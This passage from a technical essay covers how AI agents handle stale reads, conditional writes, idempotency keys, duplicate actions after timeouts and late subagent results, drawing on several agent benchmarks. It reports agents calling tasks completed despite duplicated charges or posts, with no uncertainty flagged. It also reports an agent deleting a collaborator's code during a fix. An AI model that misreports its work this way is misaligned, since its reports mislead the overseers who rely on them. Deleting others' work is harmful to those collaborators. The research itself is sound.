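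Concord records which file each tool result came from, which lines it covers, and a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. If someone edits those lines, Concord corrects the old text in place when the change is small. If the change is larger, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. Either way, the outdated text is gone, so the model doesn't have to choose between two versions.

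The test suits Concord well because every task changed exactly the fact the agent needed, and Concord can correct a small edit, such as a swapped name or date, in place. A rewritten draft would more often require the agent to read the file again. The test also can't measure how often agents go wrong in normal use, where most files don't change, or how many unnecessary alerts they would get. Agents without help didn't reason badly when they trusted the file they had just read, since nothing indicated a change. This version of Concord detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss changes a colleague saves in an ordinary editor.

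### Writing from an old copy

Writing from an old copy can do more damage than answering from one, because it can destroy someone else's work rather than just produce one wrong answer. This is the *lost update* from the release-note example, where X's save erased Y's correction. It happens easily when agents share data. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once under last-write-wins, and in all 20 trials some work disappeared without any error message.

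Reading again just before writing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone can still save a change between the reading and the writing. A *conditional write* closes that gap. The agent's request names the version it read, and the storage system carries out the write only if that version is still in place:

1. The agent reads version 7 of the release note.
2. A colleague corrects the timeout and saves version 8.
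3. The agent sends its new date with the condition "only if the note is still at version 7".
4. The system rejects the write, and version 8 stays as it is.
5. The agent reads version 8, adds the new date to it, and writes again on the condition that the note is still at version 8.

The system then saves version 9, with both changes. Because it checks the version and saves in a single operation, no one else can write between the two steps. The web has long had such a mechanism, and Fielding, who edited an earlier version of the mechanism's standard, says it prevents lost updates.

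The harness should record which version of the state a model read, because models sometimes report the version number incorrectly. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models that proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. The systems' state changed before the proposals took effect. When the check before a write used the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions still led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the new version, so the write went through. When the software used its own record of what the model had read, there were no unsafe writes in the same cases.

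A check on one file misses the conflicts between files mentioned earlier, where what an agent writes to one file depends on an old copy of another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM that checks both. It records the version of every file an agent has read, and it accepts a write only if

version the agent saw = current version, for every file the agent has read.

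After a rejection, the agent receives the current text of the file it wanted to change, any changes made since it last read that file, and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also gets exclusive access to the file for a short time, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work.

On 16 programming projects, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 under STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With the two other models tested, a single agent did slightly better than STORM on this average, although STORM passed more tests in total. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the version check, since agents under STORM could also see one another's code as it appeared.

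Version checks also stop harmless writes. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation. If the dataset then fails a new validation, the version number rises from 17 to 18, and the release should stop. But an entry in the audit record raises the number by the same amount, even though the release would still be fine. In a scripted test with 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the writes.

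The alternative is to check only the facts that matter, in this case whether the data still counts as valid. That method blocked none of the harmless cases and stopped every dangerous change covered by its list of conditions. But it missed all five kinds of danger that Zheng and colleagues had left off the list, such as an approval that had since expired. The version check caught three of the five. For drafts, I'd start with the version check, because it is hard to list in advance every fact that a paragraph depends on, and a missed conflict can destroy someone's work, while an unnecessary rejection usually requires only one extra reading.

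### What happens after a rejection

http.dev's *if match* describes the correct response to a rejected write on the web, which is to fetch the current version, reapply the change to it, and send the result with the new version label. Sending the original request again fails every time. A worse mistake is to fetch the new label and attach it to the old text. The write then succeeds and erases the other person's change, because the system compares only the labels.

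Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of a rejection affects what models do next. They took 1,839 cases in which a change had made the action unsafe, so that no retry could be right, and gave four small models different messages:

| What the message contained | Models that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
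| A required condition no longer holds, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition no longer holds, and the value found | 1.6% |

In the first row, the outdated copy could make the action look safe, so a retry was often reasonable given the model's evidence. Reading again helps only if it reaches the live source. The retries in the second row are harder to excuse because the message contained the current data. Most of them came from Llama-3.2-3B, which retried in 86.7% of its cases, while the other three models did so in less than 10%. Larger models would probably do better throughout. Still, a harness can easily include the reason and the current value in the error message, which prevented almost all the retries in this test.

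Repeated rejections aren't always the model's fault. In *fix*, anandgupta42 (2026), a developer of one coding agent, traced 54% of 4,500 errors from two days of use to a faulty check for changed files. For one user, the agent had retried an edit to a single file 782 times. The software used its own clock to record when the agent read a file, then compared that time with the file's modification time, which came from the file system. On some computers the two clocks disagreed, so a file could seem to have changed after the agent read it when it hadn't. An agent that correctly read the file again could still get the same error.

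The corrected software compares the file's modification time with the one it had at the last reading and ignores differences of up to two seconds, so it could miss a real change made within two seconds of another. A version number or a hash needs no such allowance. We can't tell from one vendor's account of its own product how common the problem is elsewhere. But the 782 attempts are a reason for any agent to stop after a few identical rejections and report the problem.

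### Do models notice that time has passed?

An agent often gets no alert or rejection when something has changed, so it has to judge from the time that has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations. In each one, an agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the old result would answer. The subjects range from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change within seconds.

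Each conversation has three versions with different gaps before the last question. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for subjects that change slowly, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for those that change quickly. At least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer directly, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

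Each model's score was the average of two rates: how often it made a new tool call when people wanted one, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always looks things up would score 50%, and so would one that guesses. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the text showed how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%.

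Timestamps made most models look things up more often, including when people saw no need for it. Models also made more tool calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may have been using the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed. Stating the elapsed time in the message raised scores by at most four points, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The Qwen3 models' reasoning contained words such as "time" or "date" in only 9% to 16% of cases.

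A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with example rules clearly helped o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from OpenAI, but did little for most others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. They trained five small models on 50 of the 76 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so what they learned carried over to new subjects.

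The scores measure agreement with people's preferences, though, not whether the information had changed. The largest of the trained models had 8 billion parameters, and all 18 models in the main test are now old.

Newer models check the time more readily but don't always use what they find. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user returns after a gap. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for May 6 and returns on June 5 to ask how to plan the evening. The agent's notes still contain the instructions to fast and rest before the appointment. Four models with visible reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 such cases.

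Su and colleagues then looked at 346 answers in which these models had the date, from the clock or the prompt. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the appointment had passed. Yet 120 of the answers still treated it as upcoming, for example by telling the user to prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in about two thirds of its answers, but the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did, so the problem may be disappearing.

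Stating today's date in the prompt reduced the number of such answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Stating that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123. Similarly, with Concord, correcting the text helped more than warning about it. A harness that rereads a source should therefore state the conclusion, such as "the timeout is now 60 seconds, so note A is out of date", instead of leaving the model to compare two readings.

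### A rule for reading again

The decision to read again depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the source has changed in a way that matters, H the harm of acting on an old copy, and c the cost of reading. An agent that acts without reading has an expected loss of p × H. If it reads first, it pays c and avoids that loss. It should therefore read again when

p × H > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the effort of rereading the settings file counts as 1 unit of loss and a wrong timeout in the release note counts as 50. If there is a 5% chance that the file has changed, the expected loss from not rereading is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than 1, so the agent should read the file again. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so the agent should go ahead without rereading. The two losses are equal when the chance is 1/50, or 2%.

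The harm a mistake would do matters as much as its probability. Suppose the agent is about to email the note to every customer, and a mistake would do 5,000 units of harm. Even a 0.1% chance of a mistake gives an expected loss of 5 units, so the agent should read the source again before sending.

To estimate p, we can use a formula from Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt), so

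p = 1 − e^(−λt).

Say the timeout changes once every 100 hours on average, so λ is 0.01 per hour. In the two cases above, the chance p that it has changed is about 0.1% six minutes after the last reading and about 5% after five hours. The agent should reread the source once about two hours have passed. A note that lists ten such settings goes out of date much sooner. If they change independently, the chance that at least one has changed after five hours is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

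Real changes tend to come in bursts, as Merimi and colleagues acknowledge, so specific evidence should override the formula. If the agent has just run a program that reformats files, or knows that a colleague is editing the settings, p is high however recently it read them. Two copies that disagree are also a good reason to reread the source.

The rule assumes that the agent acts as soon as it has read the source. Merimi and colleagues give an example of what happens if it waits. An assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30, and at 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut that will affect the restaurant. The choice was right when the assistant made it, and more checking at 13:05 could not have revealed the problem. If the time between the decision and the action is w, the chance that a fact still holds when the agent acts is at most e^(−λw), however fresh the information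 was at the start.

If our agent reads the timeout and schedules the announcement for 20 hours later, there is an 18% chance that the value changes in between. The agent should read the timeout again just before the announcement goes out, or have the harness cancel the announcement if the settings file has changed. A conditional write protects files in the same way, because it checks for changes at the moment of writing. These checks don't prevent the agent from sending the same announcement twice, because a current timeout doesn't show whether customers already have the email.

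### Isn't constant re-reading wasteful?

The rule doesn't require a model to reread the source every time, which would be wasteful. Cheng and colleagues count an unnecessary tool call as an error too, and give the radius of the Earth as an example of something not worth looking up twice.

Reading the source again uses tokens and can also cause mistakes. Each reading adds another copy to the context, and if the old copies stay there, a weaker model has more old values it could use by mistake. A model may also abandon a good decision after reading news that gives no reason to change it. Merimi and colleagues tested this with reports that were related to a decision but didn't affect it, such as a closure that would be over before the user arrived. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of its decisions, but Qwen3-235B kept only 41% and Ministral 8B 19%. An agent should therefore read only the lines it needs,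 and a harness should remove or correct the copy that a new reading replaces.

Checking whether a source has changed usually takes much less work than reading it. In a *conditional read*, the reader requests the contents only if they differ from the version it already has. If nothing has changed, the reply is very short. Fielding calls conditional reads the most efficient way to keep stored copies of web pages up to date. For local files, the harness can compare hashes without involving the model.

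This changes the earlier result. Suppose such a check takes 0.02 units, compared with 1 for a full reading. If there is a 0.1% chance that the file has changed, checking first and rereading only when needed takes 0.021 units on average, less than the expected loss of 0.05. So it's worth checking the settings file even six minutes after the last reading, although it wouldn't be worth reading it in full.

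## How can a model avoid repeating an action that already took effect?

Suppose an agent asks a publishing service to post a release announcement, and the harness reports a *timeout* because no reply arrived within a set time. The request may never have reached the service, the service may have published the post but its reply got lost, or the service may still be working on the request. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. If it sends the request again, readers may see two announcements, and if it doesn't, they may see none.

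Some error messages also leave the agent unable to tell whether its action took effect. HTTP 500 is a general code for a fault inside a web service, and the service can return it after it has already acted. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, advises treating the outcome of such a request as unknown.

### Delivery and effect

If a sender makes each request only once, the action happens *at most once*, and perhaps never. If the sender repeats the request until it gets a confirmation, it has *at-least-once delivery*, so the request arrives but may do so several times. Both are fairly easy, according to *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon Web Services. Making the action happen exactly once is harder.

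The usual solution combines at-least-once delivery with a service where repeating a request has no further effect. A request to email a customer may arrive three times, but the customer gets only one email. Engineers call this an *exactly-once effect*.

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to the ticket isn't. Even an idempotent action can do harm if it arrives late. For example, a delayed request to set a timeout to 60 seconds will overwrite a colleague's more recent increase to 90, unless the request is a conditional write.

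An *idempotency key* makes other actions idempotent too. The sender includes a unique label for the action in the request. If the service hasn't received that key before, it carries out the request and stores the result under the key. Otherwise, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common format for web services. Under this draft, a service also refuses a repeat that arrives while the original is still running, and one that reuses the key with different content.

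### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions, and whether this depends on the model, the harness or the service. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media posts, customer charges, tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Idempotency keys are accepted only for charges and for posts on one of the social platforms. Some services take up to three minutes to list new entries, and one platform has no list of posts.

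LIMBO can produce twelve faults:

- four kinds of timeout, in which the service never acts, acts but its reply gets lost, acts 90 seconds after the agent sent the request, or acts after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours
- two kinds of HTTP 500, one where nothing happened and one where the action succeeded
- a batch of database entries that stops halfway
- a network that delivers one request twice and reports success
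- four plain errors, such as a rate limit, where nothing has happened and the message makes that clear

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, mostly in a minimal harness and partly in three commercial ones, and instructed the agents to make every action happen exactly once. The software recorded every real effect in a ledger hidden from the agents and graded each episode against it. A duplicate counted even if the agent later undid it, since a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has still been charged twice.

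These percentages show how often an episode had a duplicate when the action had taken effect. The first column of figures covers lost replies, misleading 500 errors and half-finished batches.

| Model | Reading back can settle it | Original acts 90 seconds after sending | Network delivers twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
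| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. When only the reply was lost, they produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always looked for the post or charge before trying again. A misleading 500 error raised this to 8%. The rate was 56% when the original request was still in progress and 74% with double delivery.

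The 74% is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because in those episodes the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has nothing to recover from. Only a key sent with the first request could have helped, so the figure mainly reflects how many of the test's actions accept a key.

The late requests are more interesting because the agent does see a timeout. Across both faults, differences between services accounted for 81% of the variation explained by Li's statistical model, and differences between models for only 8%. A model's choices still have some effect, since GPT-6 Astra's 25% is far below Claude Opus 5.5's 68%. Commercial harnesses made almost no difference.

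The instruction to act exactly once also helped. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that reading back can settle, and from 58% to 71% on late requests. The weaker models accounted for most of the first increase. Everyday instructions rarely include such a sentence, so real rates may be higher than those in the table.

### A careful retry that goes wrong

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce Juniper version 1.0.5 on two platforms. The middle column shows what happened on LinkedIn, which doesn't accept keys in LIMBO. The right-hand column shows what would have happened if LinkedIn had accepted keys and the agent had sent the same one both times.

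| Event | Without a key | With the same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes the post and gets a timeout | The request is still in progress | The request is still in progress |
| The agent lists recent posts | The announcement isn't there | The announcement isn't there |
| The agent publishes again | A post appears | A post appears, and the service stores the key |
| The original request lands, 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A second post appears | The service recognises the key and adds nothing |
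| The agent reports that the task is complete | Readers see two announcements | Readers see one announcement |

The agent followed the standard advice and checked before retrying. It correctly found that no post existed at that moment, but the list can be empty while a post is still on its way.

Waiting before the retry didn't help the agents either. In 123 episodes with a late request, the agent waited at least a minute before sending again, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of them involved services whose lists lag. The agents waited for the documented lag but started counting from the error. An email that goes out after 90 seconds may take another two minutes to show up in the Sent folder, so the agent may not see it there until three and a half minutes after sending the request.

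### Why checking can't always work

Li proves that even a careful model cannot solve this problem if the service accepts no key and gives no limit on how long a request can take. Suppose two situations begin with the same timeout, but the request is lost for good in one and takes effect a time δ after the timeout in the other. Let λ be the delay before a new entry appears in the service's list.

1. Take any method of recovery that relies only on what the agent can observe, and suppose that it always completes the task within some time T when the request is lost.
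2. If the request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. The method must therefore do so no later than T after the timeout.
3. Now suppose the request is merely slow, with δ greater than T + λ. Up to the moment of the retry, every reading gives the same result as if the request were lost.
4. The agent has seen the same things, so the method makes it send the request again here too.
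5. The original then takes effect as well, and the action has happened twice.

An agent that always retries within ten minutes will duplicate the action if its first request arrives after an hour. Only never retrying rules out duplicates, but it leaves the task undone whenever the request is lost.

The proof no longer applies if the agent has other information. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within time Δ, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then trust the list. A person who can see the service's queue could also tell the agent whether the request is still running.

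A key lets the agent retry a request without knowing what happened to the original. Suppose the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then send the same request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Every copy carries that key, including the slow original and any copy that the network adds, so at most one takes effect. The confirmation means that one did, so the action happens exactly once.

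### What happens when every service takes keys

Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, and retested four of the models. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without a reminder. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. When software attached the keys automatically and checked before retries, 99% of tasks ended with every action done exactly once. *UndoBench* (2026), a separate test of how agents recover from faults, found no duplicates in 960 runs once every service recognised repeats.

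The remaining failures came from how agents used the keys, since a key can prevent a duplicate only if the first request carried it too. After a late request, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice.

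Agents can also pick the wrong key if several are in the context. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this with prompts that gave the original key and the service's rules, and in some versions a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna made the correct retry in 39 of 40 cases when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. An agent's old notes could easily contain keys from several actions, so a note should state which action each key belongs to.

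Reusing the same key is easier if the key comes from the action itself. In one of Li's episodes, the agent used "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", which names the product, version, action and platform. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time slot. Their software keeps that key for its own retries. But if a model loses track and issues a new call, the key would change if the model reworded the post or the next time slot had begun. AWS advises against using timestamps as keys because clocks disagree and two senders can pick the same time.

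A safer design has the harness create one key for each intended action, save it outside the context before sending, and attach it to every attempt. The harness can then restore the key after compaction or a crash. If the agent later announces a corrected release note, that is a new action and needs a new key. Keys would also help the agent judge whether the two "release announced" messages in its context record the same announcement. They do if they share a key, while different keys suggest there may have been two announcements.

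### Old keys and missing answers

Stripe promises to keep idempotency keys for at least 24 hours, and after that the same key can trigger a new charge. If an agent resumes a job after two days and finds an old key in its notes, retrying with it may be no safer than retrying without one. If a request's outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe advises developers to stop retrying with either the old key or a new one and look for the charge or other object. If that doesn't show whether the request took effect, the developer should contact Stripe before repeating the operation.

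A safe retry may not reveal whether the original action took effect. Stripe stores results even when they are HTTP 500 errors, so a retry with the same idempotency key can return the same error. This prevents a second charge, but the agent still has to look up whether the first one went through.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this difference by deliberately interrupting agents' tool calls. Xu's software recorded each action in a ledger before sending it, attached a key, and checked the status of unfinished actions with the target service after a crash. Across 200 cases of crashes and repeated requests, it produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. When Xu disabled only the status check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't confirm that the action had happened.

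If the agent records "announced" only after the service confirms, a crash between the announcement and the record leaves no trace of a message that customers may already have read. If it first records "about to announce, key K", the next session can at least check whether that announcement went out. Xu's full system ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version, so it makes most sense for actions where a duplicate would do real harm.

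Many services don't support idempotency keys, and an agent can't assume that a service will honor them unless its documentation says so. The draft by Jena and Dalal expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common way to connect agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as idempotent. But nothing enforces the mark, and agent software must distrust it unless it trusts the server that provides the tool. Without a mark, the software should assume that repeating a call could have a further effect.

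### How far waiting gets

Li also tested harness software that held back each retry until a set time had passed since the original request, plus any documented delay in the list, and then checked once more. The table gives the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once, followed by the average length of an episode in simulated minutes:

| Policy | Original takes 90 seconds | Original takes 40 seconds to two hours |
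|---|---|---|
| No added waiting | 39% / 2.9 | 34% / 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% / 3.2 | 42% / 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% / 3.8 | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% / 6.2 | 67% / 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% / 49.9 |
| Keys on every action | 91% / 0.9 | 92% / 0.9 |

Waiting works very well if all requests finish within a short, known time. It even did better than keys here, because agents sometimes forgot to send a key at first. With long and unpredictable delays, an hour of waiting still left duplicates in 16% of episodes. Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages don't describe any real service. Few real services publish a limit on how long requests take, and an agent without that information can't tell which of these cases applies.

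### What to do when there is no key

Suppose the announcement has timed out, the platform takes no keys, and a search finds nothing. Liu and colleagues work out how many announcements each choice leads to:

| Choice | Original was lost | Original is still on its way | Original is published but not yet listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under their rule, an agent may retry without a valid key only if the evidence shows that the earlier attempt has not taken effect and will not do so later. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish either. Retrying without this evidence breaks the rule even if it turns out well, because the agent had no way to know that it would.

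This rule suits emails and payments, but it seems too strict for actions that do little harm when repeated, such as an automated test run. Let q be the chance that the original never takes effect, M the harm if the action is missing, and D the harm of a duplicate. Sending again has the lower expected harm when

q × M > (1 − q) × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q, the probability that an announcement email to every customer hasn't been sent, is 90%, and that a missing announcement does 10 units of harm before someone notices. If a duplicate does 200 units, sending again has an expected harm of 0.1 × 200 = 20, compared with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for not sending, so the agent shouldn't send again. For a test run whose repetition does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of a retry is only 0.1, so the agent should retry.

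There is no sign that models distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions on their own. Li found that after an unclear error, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that agents take more care with irreversible actions.

An agent without a key should still search for the post, since finding it shows that the action took effect. If the search finds nothing, the agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the post and search again later, in case the request was slow. It should retry an action that would do harm if repeated only when a documented time limit and any listing delay have both passed and a search still finds nothing. Otherwise it should ask someone who can find out, or hold off on retrying and report that the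 action is unconfirmed.

Asking the human operator worked well in LIMBO. On the platform with no list of posts, the frontier models asked in 87% of the relevant episodes and caused duplicates in 13% of episodes. On services with an up-to-date list, where they mostly checked the list and trusted the result, they caused duplicates in 28%. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which a real colleague may not do.

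Harness features meant to help can make matters worse. When software automatically retried failed requests without showing the model, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another version, the software told the model that it would check before letting any identical request through. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The message gave the model false confidence, because the software's check couldn't detect requests in progress either.

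### Reporting an uncertain outcome

At the end of each episode, the agents in LIMBO had to report the task as completed, partial or failed, and list any operations whose outcome they weren't sure of. In 1,279 episodes of the main experiment, an action had happened at least twice. The agents reported 90% of these as completed, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A person reading those reports would have no reason to look for a second charge or post.

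Some of these reports were reasonable, because after a double delivery the agent has seen only a normal confirmation. Such cases probably make up a large share of the 1,279. But when a request times out and the agent retries without a key, it has evidence that there may be two posts, even if the retry succeeds. In the Juniper episode, an accurate agent would have reported that the first request timed out, that it published again after finding no post, and that someone should check for a second one.

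If the agent decides not to retry, it should report the task as partial and describe what it knows: "I sent the announcement at 10:00 and got a timeout. At 10:05 it wasn't in the list of posts. I haven't sent it again, and it may still appear." The reader can then check the platform before publishing the announcement by hand. The agent should include such a warning only when an action's result is unclear, because people would soon learn to ignore a warning that came with every action.

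The agent's own notes need the same wording, because a later session may have no other record. A session that reads only "announced" will skip an announcement that perhaps never went out, while one that reads "announcement failed" will probably send a second one. A better note would be "announcement sent at 10:00, outcome unknown, no key, not repeated", followed by where the next session can check.

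## How should a model handle results that arrive late, out of order or twice?

An agent waiting to learn whether an announcement went out can work on other parts of the job. This is *asynchronous* work, in which the agent starts a task, moves on, and handles the result when it arrives. Agents mostly work this way with subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents in Claude Code run in the background by default. The main agent may have made several decisions by the time a subagent's summary arrives, and the summary may not include which version of the files the subagent looked at.

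### True when written, wrong when read

An accurate report can be out of date by the time the main agent reads it. In the earlier case from Zeng and colleagues, one subagent reported that all tests passed, and then another subagent's cleanup changed the code. If the tests ran on version 4 and the cleanup produced version 5, nobody has tested the version the main agent is about to release. The main agent should adapt the pending patch to the new code, keep the server setup that a third subagent has finished, and rerun the tests that the cleanup affects.

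Such gaps are longer for agents than for ordinary software. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on conflicts between agents, that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, whereas a tool call takes milliseconds. In their example, agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that uses one of them. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function. Both do their jobs correctly, but A's code now calls a function that doesn't exist.

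Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives this error an exact definition under the name *stale generation*. It occurs when

time A reads < time B writes < time A saves, and the value A read ≠ the value B wrote.

For example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th. A subagent's report can go out of date in the same way while the subagent is writing it, and also between when it is finished and when the main agent reads it.

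A correction can also arrive while a model is still working out its answer. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), Qwen models could take in such corrections, but accuracy fell when the corrections came later, and some came after the model had already answered.

### How well agents respond

Subagents finish at unpredictable times, which makes it hard to compare how different models respond. Async-RBench, a set of tests by Zeng and colleagues, therefore controls when results are delivered. The subagents really run, but software holds each result until the project reaches a certain state or a maximum time passes. For instance, the software is meant to release an old shopping-cart offer only after the agent has saved the newer agreement. The main agent has to judge for itself whether a result is current and what it affects.

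The 200 tasks fall evenly into eight scenarios. For each task, the researchers listed what the main agent must change after the report, what sound work it must preserve, what it must avoid doing, and what it must check again. P is the agent's average score on whichever of these apply, from 0 to 1. Q, also from 0 to 1, measures whether the final state is right. The overall score is

100 × (P + Q) / 2.

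In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra had to add speed and memory requirements to a research proposal. It did so and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised text. This task had no prohibited actions, so P was (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3. If an agent does something prohibited and later repairs it, the repair can raise Q but doesn't restore the points lost in P.

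Nine agents attempted every task three times. Their overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5:

| Scenario | Example | Average score | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative result arrives late | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Stale or misordered result | An old offer arrives after a newer agreement | 40.2 | 53.4 |
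| Conflicting results | New evidence on a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the causes | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| Duplicate or replay | A completion message arrives again | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Partial result before the full one | Some spreadsheet columns arrive before the complete merge | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| Subagent failure | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Change of scope or dependencies | Audio planned for one slide has to play across several | 57.5 | 69.4 |
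| Delay while resources shrink | A key diagnosis is late and fewer subagents can run | 60.7 | 85.9 |

The score for duplicates is only 8.6, even though the right response is mostly to leave things alone. Early finishes may explain part of this, because a run also scores zero if the main agent finishes before the report arrives, and a repeated completion message is likely to come near the end. The scenarios also use different tasks, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the gaps between them don't prove that preserving sound work is the main difficulty.

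The tasks were solvable, since a program that knew the correct response to each report scored at least 96. Three of the models scored between 19.2 and 39.7 when they had seen the report, and between 3.7 and 16.1 when they had to continue as if they hadn't. So the models were using the reports but missing much of what they implied.

Agents completed 29.7% of the tasks when they received all the results together at the end, and 26.0% when results arrived one at a time. In one failure, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer before receiving a plan it needed from a subagent, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related fault in mostly 2025 models, which often continued a task before the result it depended on had come back. While an agent waits, it should do work that doesn't need the missing result, and it should check for unfinished subagents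 before it ends the job.

Async-RBench didn't include the strongest models available. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on programming tasks that change midway. They saved each run partway through and continued it twice, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the continuations without a change and 25% of those with one. When the change left the agent with evidence about an earlier state of the code, no system succeeded in both continuations of any case. This may partly reflect the strict scoring, which counts a single missed check as failure. Still, the results give no sign that stronger models have solved the problem.

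### Ignoring a report or redoing everything

An agent that ignores a report undermining its work may deliver something its own evidence no longer supports. An agent can also redo work that was still sound, which takes time, may repeat an action such as sending an email, and can discard results it had already checked.

Telling agents to replan after every result doesn't help much. Zeng and colleagues gave three agents this instruction, telling them to keep completed work and rebuild the rest of the plan. Scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the gain may be small because rebuilding is ineffective or because the agents often skipped it.

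A revision that is too broad can also destroy someone else's work. In one case from *SWE-Shift*, a collaborator adds a new interface to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol is fixing a bug. The agent uses the interface at first, then removes it as part of its fix. All 39 original tests still pass, so the loss of the collaborator's work can't be detected from the tests alone.

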